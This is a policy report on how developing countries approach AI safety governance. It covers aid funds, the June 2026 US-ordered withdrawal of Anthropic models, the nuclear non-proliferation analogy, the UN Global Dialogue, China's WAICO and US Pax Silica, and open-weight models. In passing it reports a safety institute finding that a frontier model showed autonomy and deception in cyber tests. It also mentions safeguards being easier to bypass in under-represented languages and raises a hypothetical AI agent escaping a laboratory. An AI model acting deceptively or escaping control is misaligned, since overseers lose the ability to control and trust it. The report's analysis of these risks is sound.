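| Offer | Sum | Who would pay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion target | Governments, foundations and companies, all voluntarily | Proposal |
| Regional GPU pools | None stated | Governments, companies and foundations | Proposal |
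| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $10 billion, going by its name | Money the partners aim to mobilise | Starting in five countries |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | $10 billion | To be raised | Proposal |
| Kigali summit's fund | $60 billion | To be raised | Announced in 2025 |

Development banks often use "mobilise" for loans and private investment as well as grants. A telecoms company may be able to repay a loan for a data centre, but a safety team at a health ministry has no income to repay one. The African funds wouldn't help Barbados either. The UN's report found that even if the Kigali fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still be without support.

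### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including the European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July, when the US government lifted the order. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that the government's stated reason for the order proved overstated.

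The withdrawal lasted 19 days. A hospital in Nairobi that had built its triage service on one of these models would have had to find a replacement within hours, without knowing that the interruption would be short. The order applied to foreigners regardless of their conduct. Even NATO members lost access, so Kenya couldn't have protected itself by signing a safety declaration or being on good terms with Washington.

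In India the restrictions prompted calls to speed up work on sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country controls itself. Khan reports in *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations* (2026) that in September, ministers at the AIM Congress, an investment conference, wanted joint action to avoid the "colonisation" of advanced technology. They were discussing the wider gap in investment, so this is weak evidence of how governments saw the order itself. The order was a recent example when Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council about "technological exclusion", though he may not have had it in mind.

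The episode supports the fear of exclusion, but it does not support the idea that international safety rules cause it, because the United States acted alone, under its own export law and on grounds of national security. An international agreement might even have helped if it had required the United States to give notice or keep hospitals connected.

### Trusted partners

The order was still in force when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven advanced economies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could let countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in News Times. The partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

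The report names no emerging economy as a possible partner, and none is known to have received an offer. Washington lifted the order two weeks later, which made the question less urgent for the Europeans who had raised it.

India, Brazil and the Emirates would like access in return for accepting common safety rules, but such a scheme might also require them to take a side between the United States and China, with which they also trade. Much would depend on the criteria. If any country could qualify by securing its systems and reporting incidents, Kenya would know what to do and could complain if the United States still refused. If the members simply admitted their friends, the scheme would be the gatekeeping that Pakistan warned about, and excluded countries would have good reason to download Chinese open-weight models instead.

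### The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

The best-known bargain of this type is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to support "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five also promise to negotiate on disarmament.

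As with the technology the treaty covers, a few countries hold AI, which has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Other countries want the peaceful uses, and common rules could make suppliers more willing to share. The treaty does not specify how much technology is to be exchanged, and the AI declarations have the same weakness.

The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also explains some of the mistrust. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened controls, including on sales to countries that had kept their promises. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never joined the treaty but was by then a strategic partner of the United States. A government could conclude that friendship with a supplier is worth more than complying with the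 treaty.

The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails mainly over what each side gives up. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined the treaty in 1991, and several other members had industries that could have built a bomb. Kenya can't give up frontier models because it has no means of building them. The United States and China would have to limit their own AI development while also being the main suppliers of the models, computing power and money that other countries would receive in return for their approval.

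Emerging economies do have something to trade, though. If rich countries impose strict tests, a developer could move its riskiest work to a country without them, and a government could promise not to host it. It could also promise to guard its data centres against theft and stop smugglers from re-exporting chips. These promises are worth most from countries with large data centres, such as Malaysia and the Emirates, and very little from Malawi. The poorest countries need help most but would have the least to offer in a pure exchange, so for them the case for a fund rests more on fairness and on their exposure to other countries' accidents.

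Verification would also be harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, where they can count fuel and measure its enrichment, but AI inspectors would need to enter the laboratories of the leading powers. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to about 5%, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. With AI, the same skill lets a model find a software flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

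### Whether access makes a country safer

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a country with access to a model is still exposed to risks in the technology itself. Their example is Mythos 5, the model Europe was anxious to regain. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found alarming behaviour in its cyber tests and said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A government that buys such a model also takes on the developer's decisions about how to train it.

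The argument concerns Sweden, but it applies with more force to poorer countries, which have fewer people to act on what a model finds. Suppose Sierra Leone's government runs a strong model on its civil registry and receives a list of 1,000 flaws. If three engineers can each repair two flaws a week, the work will take more than three years, and during that time an attacker who obtains the list could exploit any flaw not yet repaired. The government would still be better off than if attackers had such a model and it had none, but only if it could repair the worst flaws quickly and keep the list secret.

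Wider use can also spread harm. The scientific panel's November brief reports that models perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and that their safeguards are easier to bypass in some of them (UNIN, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). A fund that paid for a million chatbot subscriptions in such a language, but not for testing, would expose more people to these failures.

The panel's spending advice does not favour large purchases of chips. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel found data to have the highest reuse value of any investment, although they currently attract the least money. Countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and well-chosen local data. For example, a set of 5,000 checked medical questions in Krio could be used to train one model and test the next, and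 could still be useful after the processors in a regional pool had worn out.

Access is still useful for safety, because people can't test a model they can't reach. But testers need to be able to run thousands of queries, to be told when the developer changes the model and, for dangerous abilities, to use a version without safeguards. Developers could give a few trained officials in Freetown this kind of access at little cost, and it would probably do more for safety than spending the same money on subscriptions.

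A say in how developers train models is harder to get. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere to pool chips, energy and researchers and build frontier models together, so that members share decisions as well as access. By their figures, Europe has only about a tenth as much computing power in operation as the United States, and most emerging economies would contribute far less. They could, however, contribute researchers. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that members invite some of them to return. India might attract enough of them to earn a share in the decisions, but Malawi or Barbados would depend on the other members' generosity for a place in such a partnership.

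## The United Nations: resolutions, votes and the Global Dialogue

Most developing countries want governments to discuss AI in the UN General Assembly, where Malawi's vote counts as much as that of the United States. By contrast, Malawi could join a partnership to build frontier models only if richer members let it in. The Assembly adopted three resolutions on civilian AI by consensus in 2024 and 2025, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. None of this has created a binding rule for AI developers. Most of the same governments do want a treaty on autonomous weapons, so their record there helps to test whether they object to binding AI rules in general.

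### Why developing countries prefer the UN

In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising Guterres, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts and statements by the G7 and the G20. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of the initiatives, and that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them.

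Part of this gap was unavoidable, because a country outside the G7 can't join a G7 statement. The figure of 118 countries left out is also out of date, though Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes, still cited it in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the session on safety. By then about 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. If that counted as an eighth initiative, no more than about 100 countries would be left out.

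By a later count, 111 participants in the Geneva Dialogue had never before joined a discussion on AI. If these were national delegations, they made up about two-thirds of the 163 that attended, which would be strong evidence that the UN reaches governments the summits missed. But the 111 may have been individuals, in which case they made up less than 4% of the people there.

Small governments also have a practical reason to prefer one forum. In a May 2026 policy brief, the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, argues that holding AI talks in many forums with overlapping agendas has sometimes sidelined these countries' priorities. A ministry with two officials working on AI can perhaps follow the UN, but not also the G20, BRICS and a summit series whose theme changes with each host.

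Larger countries have more choice of forum. France brought India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea into the G7's AI discussions in June, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, but Malawi and the Maldives were not among the guests. Exclusion can't fully explain support for the UN, though, because Brazil gets invited and still argued in New Delhi that only the UN could provide inclusive governance geared to development, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*.

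In April the Group of 77 asked the organisers to offer travel support so that developing countries could take part in the Dialogue. Thirty of the UN's 193 members did not send a delegation.

### Three resolutions without a vote

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI governance, proposed by the United States, in March 2024. In July it adopted a Chinese proposal on capacity building. The two governments supported each other's texts, which they would be less likely to do now. In September 2024 UN members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Members took another eleven months to negotiate how the panel and the dialogue would work.

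| Resolution | Who led it | What it contains on safety | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265 (March 2024), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China | Encourages testing and risk reduction before deployment; asks states to stop using systems that can't comply with human rights law | Consensus |
| 78/311 (July 2024), on capacity building | China, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support | Mostly general references to safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the main subject is help for developing countries | Consensus |
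| 79/325 (August 2025), on the Panel and the Dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations | Asks the Panel to assess risks; makes safe AI one of seven subjects for the Dialogue | Consensus |

All three resolutions exclude military AI. They are also only recommendations to states, which helps explain why governments with very different interests let them pass. Consensus means only that no state objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, so Nigeria and Indonesia may not have wanted every clause.

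Even so, the March resolution makes it harder to argue that emerging economies reject testing before release. All of them were free to oppose its language on testing, and none forced a vote. Two years later, the New Delhi declaration, which was also not legally binding, didn't mention such testing. The two texts probably differ because of who drafted them and what the drafters wanted. The American government, which drafted the 2024 resolution, was trying to spread its own ideas about safe AI.

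### The Scientific Panel

Resolution 79/325 gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the modest task of assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote.

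The Panel's members elected Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio of Canada as co-chairs in March. Seven working groups then wrote a preliminary report in about six weeks. In June, ahead of the Dialogue, the Panel warned that AI might do "catastrophic harm", with or without a malicious user, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The Panel, which has members from every region, thus brought back a word that governments had accepted at Bletchley Park and then stopped using in their summit declarations.

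Ressa told the delegates in Geneva that the report contained only what all 40 members could agree on. She called it the floor of their concern, not the ceiling, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening day. Including only points of agreement makes the findings hard to dismiss as the opinion of a worried minority, but it also means that governments can't learn from the report how many members fear something worse.

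The Panel reaches its conclusions independently but relies on developers for much of its evidence. One of its working groups reported that safety checks currently depend on companies' goodwill and on what they choose to disclose. The Panel has no right to enter a laboratory or demand documents, so it can't include a failed test that a developer such as OpenAI withholds.

The Panel's reports also must not prescribe policy to governments. Ressa and Bengio left that task to the Dialogue.

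### What the Group of 77 asked for in Geneva

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It has no mandate to make binding decisions, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains. More than 60 ministers came to the first meeting, on 6 and 7 July, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts total attendance at over 3,000. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, who co-chaired it with Estonia's ambassador, said that many member states had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

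Ministers had three minutes each to speak, and representatives of groups of countries had five. The organisers switched off the microphone when the time ran out. Kenya's minister was cut off mid-sentence, and on the second afternoon the chairs apologised to governments that had not been able to speak.

Uruguay's ambassador, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and the UN as the most legitimate forum for cooperation on it (Group of 77, 2026). The group asked for permanent support for capacity building, working arrangements to finance it, a Dialogue that leads to practical help, and better coordination within the UN.

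Safety comes near the end of the written statement, which reflects the Group's priorities. The Group accepts that transparency, accountability, human oversight and protection against bias are essential, but adds that countries need concrete support to put them into practice. The ambassador's microphone went off before she reached this paragraph, but the full text is public. The Group's 134 countries, including China, would have found it hard to agree on anything sharper about frontier models.

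The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) goes further on safety. One of its seven requests is that developing countries take a substantive part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. It also asks for institutions in these countries that can test and verify AI systems. These requests for a role in safety work are evidence against the idea that developing countries see safety only as an obstacle.

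Two of the South Centre's other requests are in tension. It wants technology transfer to be "mandated", which would oblige the companies and countries that own the technology to share it. On regulation, it wants "interoperability, not uniformity", which would leave each country, including those receiving the technology, free to make its own rules. A negotiator from a poor country has good reason to start with these requests. American and European negotiators would presumably ask recipient countries to accept some firm duty too, such as reporting incidents.

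India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, took a position close to the Group's. He wanted human oversight, respect for human rights and protection against misuse, and said that the Global South could participate meaningfully in governance only once capacity gaps had closed. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, he called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although it had no power to make decisions and India didn't propose giving it any.

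The Maldives, with about half a million people on a thousand islands, had more modest aims. Its minister, Ali Ihusaan, said that AI was a tool for public services, whose quality should not depend on how far a citizen lives from the capital. He asked the countries at the frontier to build AI "as a bridge, not as a wall". His three priorities were data systems and institutions, long-term training, and systems that work together. He didn't mention a treaty or frontier testing. Saint Kitts and Nevis, another small island state, will have some influence over the next meeting, though, because it will co-chair it with South Korea in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

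### Where the governments split

African governments agreed on what they lacked. Uganda and Lesotho aligned themselves with a joint statement by the African Group, the continent's bloc at the UN. Mohamed Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, said he was conveying a unified African position. He complained that Africa, with 1.4 billion people, had fewer than 2% of the world's data centres. He also wanted Africans to help design the rules that will govern them.

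Governments differed on how firm AI rules should be. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, gave the clearest speech by any African leader in favour of binding law. "Voluntary principles are important, but they are not enough," he said, and asked for enforceable rules within countries and across borders, with audits, remedies and clear responsibility. Mali wanted an international framework with clear rules. Lesotho preferred to work through existing regulators, such as those for health or banking.

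Malawi's minister said that countries like his lack computing power, experts and reliable electricity, yet others expect them to meet the same high standards. He called this an impossible choice: "Accept unacceptable risks or be left behind."

Indonesia's answer was "capacity before compliance". Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, asked for computing resources, technology partnerships and models in local languages, and said that a single set of rules for every country would be neither realistic nor fair. As a general principle, this could postpone safety rules indefinitely, since a government can always say it needs more capacity, but Indonesia doesn't apply it that way at home. In the same speech, Hafid described a 2025 regulation that keeps children under 16 off high-risk platforms. The regulation works because the platforms have to carry out most of it, and Hafid said they had reportedly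 deactivated five million accounts in five months.

The same distinction would help with AI. "Capacity before compliance" is a fair objection to an international rule requiring an independent audit of every AI system in a public hospital. Malawi doesn't have the auditors, so its hospitals would either break the rule or do without AI. It is a poor objection to a rule requiring developers to report serious failures to every country where they sell, because Malawi would have to do almost nothing.

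Kenya's minister, William Kabogo, took a middle position that others could probably accept. He said that interoperability was not uniformity but a "common baseline for safety". Indonesia, Lesotho and Qatar also used the word "interoperability", and it can mean very little. At the session on safety, Costa Rica's Bogantes tried to give it some content. She proposed that before the 2027 Dialogue governments should work towards:

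- shared terms and comparable classes of risk
- documentation in a consistent form
- incident reports that different countries can use
- methods for evaluating models in many languages

Mutual recognition of tests and audits would come later. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that when an AI system fails in one country, no one is legally required to report the failure across borders, and that without shared incident reports, regulators elsewhere may not hear of it before the same thing happens in their own countries.

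This work is difficult. Syed Ahmed of the Indian software company Infosys told the session that his company had tried to use AI to match requirements across different rulebooks. The model matched "transparency" in an international technical standard with "transparency" in the European Union's AI Act. He said the term in the standard meant that a developer can explain how the model reaches its results, while under the Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A company could meet one requirement without meeting the other, so somebody has to compare the rules control by control. Countries that want both their own approach and mutual recognition will have to pay for that comparison.

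López and her Estonian co-chair drew up a summary of the two days. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that it lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks, the divide in resources and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four concerns binding rules or the testing of frontier models. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. A negotiated text might have been even vaguer, since the United States told the meeting that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was "the only AI security approach agile enough".

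### The proposals for a convention

Türkiye has called for a binding UN convention on AI. Bahrain said in Geneva that it was leading exploratory work for a study of a global AI treaty, together with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that promotes the digital economy. Algeria wanted a just and responsible global agreement. These proposals are still far from a draft text. A study of a possible treaty commits Bahrain to very little, and its minister added that the initiative would respect national policy priorities.

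The UN's convention on cybercrime shows how long a treaty can take. In December 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to draft one, on a proposal from Russia. Most of the governments in favour were from developing countries, and most Western governments voted against. The Assembly adopted the finished text five years later, and it needs 40 ratifications before it takes effect. At that pace, a convention on AI that governments began to draft in 2027 would be adopted in 2032. A binding treaty would not necessarily protect people, either. Human rights groups warned that the cybercrime convention could help governments spy on their critics.

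Speed would matter less if the countries with frontier AI developers joined. A majority of states can adopt a treaty without the great powers, as 122 states did in 2017 to ban nuclear weapons, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. An AI convention adopted this way would bind Türkiye and Kenya but not the United States or, perhaps, China. Its members could still pressure American companies through access to their markets, as Macron suggested for the Paris Call. A convention that only required states to supervise developers on their own soil would do very little, because hardly any of its members would have frontier developers to supervise.

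### The votes on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person deciding on that particular attack. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that although its subject was civilian AI, the same models and chips had reached the battlefield. He wants international law to ban what he called "killer robots". Governments have discussed these weapons for over a decade under a separate treaty on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a few military powers can block them. Supporters of a ban therefore also took the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

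| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| The Assembly's First Committee, on disarmament, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

These resolutions continue the discussion but don't themselves ban anything. The first asked Guterres to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it while opposing a treaty, so a vote in favour is weak evidence that a government wants binding law. By 2025 the United States was voting against such resolutions.

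Governments' own requests are better evidence. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. The Caribbean Community repeated the call that September, and West African governments did so in Freetown in April 2024. More than 120 countries now support negotiating a treaty, and most of them are developing countries, including Brazil and Pakistan.

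Developing countries are the main supporters of binding law on the most dangerous military use of AI, and the chief opponents include the United States and Russia. Developing countries therefore do not resist binding AI rules in general.

Some governments may support a treaty on autonomous weapons because they would give up nothing under it. Sierra Leone doesn't make these weapons and could be attacked with them, so a treaty would protect it without restricting its industry. The governments that withheld support fit this explanation quite well. India, which has a large army and two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders, voted against the 2023 resolution. China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Türkiye abstained. Türkiye exports armed drones, and it could ask for a convention on AI without limiting that trade as long as the convention covered only civilian uses. Mali said in Geneva that it wanted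 clear international rules, but it voted against the weapons resolution alongside Russia, its military partner. Mali buys drones instead of making them, so a government may also resist a rule because it uses the technology.

In Geneva, only a few of these countries asked for anything like a treaty binding frontier laboratories, though the same self-interest should make them want one, since almost none of them has a frontier laboratory either. This is probably because most governments see little to gain from autonomous weapons and a great deal from medical chatbots. While a weapons treaty takes nothing away from Malawi's clinics, a civilian treaty could if it gave exporters a reason to withhold models or required audits that Malawi can't carry out.

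A vote on a narrower resolution would separate these motives. The resolution could require frontier model developers to accept outside testing and report serious incidents, exempt hospitals and small companies, and guarantee that no country loses access as a result. Governments that oppose binding rules in principle would still vote against it, but those that fear exclusion would have much less reason to. The General Assembly has not yet voted on such a resolution.

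## China's and the United States' competing offers

While UN members argue over who should write the rules for AI, China and the United States each offer individual governments technology, training and membership in its own groups. China's main group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The main American group is Pax Silica, an alliance on chip and AI supply chains that India joined in February 2026. Many emerging economies accept offers from both powers, and they face pressure to choose mostly when they buy equipment.

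### Who joined the Chinese organisation

China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but the plan did not win formal approval at that year's World AI Conference, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) named only Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other 28 founders in its account of the signing ceremony.

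Other accounts name some of the remaining signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian signatories. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Ethiopia and Cameroon. Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan also signed, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the post-Soviet countries' communications body.

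Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Xinhua reports that China counted 38 founding members by 9 November. These accounts identify 24 of them, none of which is an advanced economy.

Several large emerging economies did not join in July. Russia, Belarus, Serbia, the three Latin American signers and the African and Asian signers account for 28 of the 29 members. The other is presumably China, which would mean that Mexico, Argentina and Colombia did not join. India probably did not join either, since none of the accounts names it and Chinese officials who mentioned Laos would almost certainly have mentioned the world's most populous country. South Africa, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates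 are not named either, though one or two of them could be among the unidentified African and Asian members.

None of these governments is known to have explained its absence. India has an unresolved border dispute with China and wants to lead the Global South itself, so it had little reason to join an organisation based in Shanghai. Mexico and Argentina may have stayed out because of their close ties to Washington, but that is a guess.

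### What members get and what they promise

The founding agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, organs, decision-making and membership, according to Xinhua. The agency's summary doesn't describe how members vote or who pays. Both would matter to Laos or Togo, though a host that provides most of the budget can usually steer the programme whatever the voting rules are. On 6 November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement. Chinese officials were then still talking about getting the organisation running.

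WAICO has announced three priorities: helping members build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation; matching countries that need technology with those that supply it; and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Xinhua adds that members remain free to work with third parties and that joining won't bring "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. These assurances will appeal to governments that fear gatekeeping, and they also suggest that nobody will have to submit a model for testing.

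The most definite offer is small. At the conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, China Economic Review reports. If the places went only to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year. If they were shared among all the other emerging economies, each would get six or seven. Even so, 27 trained officials would be a large addition to the two or three people who handle AI in many small ministries. The courses' value would depend largely on whether they teach officials to test a Chinese system or only to operate one.

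The agreement says AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC lists promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among the organisation's objectives, and harmonising technical standards among its functions. Common standards could help a hospital in Vientiane if they included a test of medical advice in Lao. But they could mainly help Chinese suppliers, whose products would already meet them. The announced priorities don't include testing before release, incident reports or limits on dangerous capabilities.

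*AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026), an essay by two scholars at China Agricultural University on what Global South countries need from AI governance, makes the Chinese case more fully. It argues that governments should understand safety and ethics within the wider context of development. For example, a farming system trained mostly on data from large farms may give smallholders poor advice because it doesn't recognise local crops and soils. The essay concludes that governments can't just buy technology and must be able to assess its risks. This is a good argument for testing by the buyer, which WAICO could adopt without upsetting any member, but it doesn't address risks at the developer, such as an agent escaping from a laboratory in Hangzhou.

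Members' own reasons for joining are mostly about cooperation. Ethiopia's technology ministry said joining WAICO reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international partnership, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry also mentioned safe and fair AI, but as the organisation's aim, not as something Ethiopia had asked for.

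### BRICS and the differences within it

BRICS offers a broader test of what China's partners agree on. The group began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and South Africa joined in 2010. Its eleven members now also include Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran, according to Victor's *Brazilian and Chinese researchers discuss cooperation and ethical boundaries in AI*. Only six of the eleven are known to have joined WAICO.

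In June 2025, BRICS science ministers signed a declaration in Brasília that they aim to use to share AI infrastructure and make AI available in more languages, according to Souto, writing for the group's Brazilian presidency. In July, the group's leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN to have a central role, with each country free to regulate AI under its own laws. They also wanted more open-source cooperation, so that developing countries could adapt technology instead of only renting it. The risks they discussed included biased algorithms and disinformation. They called for protection against excessive data collection and fair payment to people whose work companies use to train AI.

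WAICO is hard to reconcile with China's agreement in Rio, only a year earlier, that the UN should be central to AI governance. China Economic Review describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. China responds that the organisation follows the UN Charter and will help carry out the Global Digital Compact. António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO can coexist with the UN if it trains officials and leaves rules to the UN. If it begins setting technical standards, its members will have two places to negotiate them, and small delegations complain about such duplication.

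Brazil shares China's preference for the UN, but its concern is protecting democracy. In Paris in February 2025, its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, said that AI left without controls in the hands of a few actors could have serious consequences for democracy, according to O Mundo Diplomático. China's rules for generative AI, by contrast, require content to uphold "core socialist values". Both countries can easily sign statements that support "sovereignty" because the word covers both a Brazilian rule meant to protect an election and a Chinese rule meant to censor criticism of the government.

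Brazil and China still do business despite this difference. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) describes closer contacts on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. In August President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek to expand Brazil's public supercomputing and develop models in Portuguese, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). Brazil's national research network will run the project. If the network also controls the finished models, Brazil will have a kind of control over them that a subscription could not provide.

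India's disagreement with China is more about who leads. India signed the Rio statement, and its foreign minister's defence of national choice at the UN would have fitted well in it. But India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash in 2020, and it has turned mainly to the United States for chips and investment.

### The American offer and its terms

In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, backed by government loans and guarantees. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the New Delhi summit that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology.

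A complete package would save Ghana from combining parts from ten suppliers, but it would also make Ghana depend on one country for all of them. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly supply can stop. American companies can offer the most capable models and chips, which China can't yet match. But the programme is a way to sell products, and its loans, like those from development banks, are little use to a ministry in Malawi with no income to repay them.

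The United States also asks buyers to help protect its supply chains. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025, at first mostly with advanced economies such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. The alliance's declaration covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Signers want to depend less on suppliers that could exploit that dependence, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries they distrust. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't name China, though China is plainly the main concern.

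India can offer engineers, a huge market and an alternative place to manufacture goods. In return it hopes for investment and steadier access to chips, and in November it signed the further supply-chain declaration with the United States and eight other countries. These commitments address security only in a narrow sense. They may keep stolen chips out of Chinese data centres, but they would not make a Bengali-language chatbot safer or ensure that the Indian government found out if an American AI agent escaped.

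Washington's opposition to global AI governance is the part of its position that costs partners least, since they can ignore it. India and the Emirates both go on taking part in UN talks. Trade terms are harder to ignore. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Two months later Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that contains several promises on digital policy:

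- It won't impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.
- It will consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests.
- It won't make American companies hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business in Malaysia.

The last of these could affect AI safety. Suppose Malaysia's regulator wanted to inspect a medical model's code and parameters before approving it. The developer could argue that the agreement forbids this, and the outcome would depend on how lawyers interpret the clause and its exceptions. Testing the finished model with 5,000 questions in Malay shouldn't raise the same objection. The agreement would therefore allow the tests Malaysia is most able to run, but make it harder to inspect a model's internals for dangerous abilities.

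It is uncertain how long such promises will last. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Malaysia and others to negotiate. This weakened the threat, but the US government has other tariff laws and still controls chip exports. Earlier that month, India had agreed to a softer version. In a joint statement, India and the United States promised to increase trade in AI chips and address "discriminatory or burdensome" digital practices, leaving the actual rules to a later agreement. An Indian law requiring independent testing would apply to Indian developers too, so it would be hard to call discriminatory, but it would be easier to call burdensome.

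### How open-weight models change the choice

A government can use Chinese AI without joining any organization or agreement. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and a Tanzanian ministry can download one, run it on a rented server and adapt it to Swahili. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can recall the copy. If the server is in Tanzania and the ministry runs it properly, citizens' questions don't go to China, though they may when people use a Chinese company's own app.

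Cost also affects the choice between open and closed models. In a hypothetical example, a tax office processes two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. A closed model at $10 per million tokens would cost it $20,000 a month. If the office could run an open model for $1 per million, including servers, it would pay $2,000 a month and save $216,000 a year. An office with little traffic might pay more for idle servers than for a subscription, but for heavy use the saving can be large enough to decide the matter before officials consider geopolitics.

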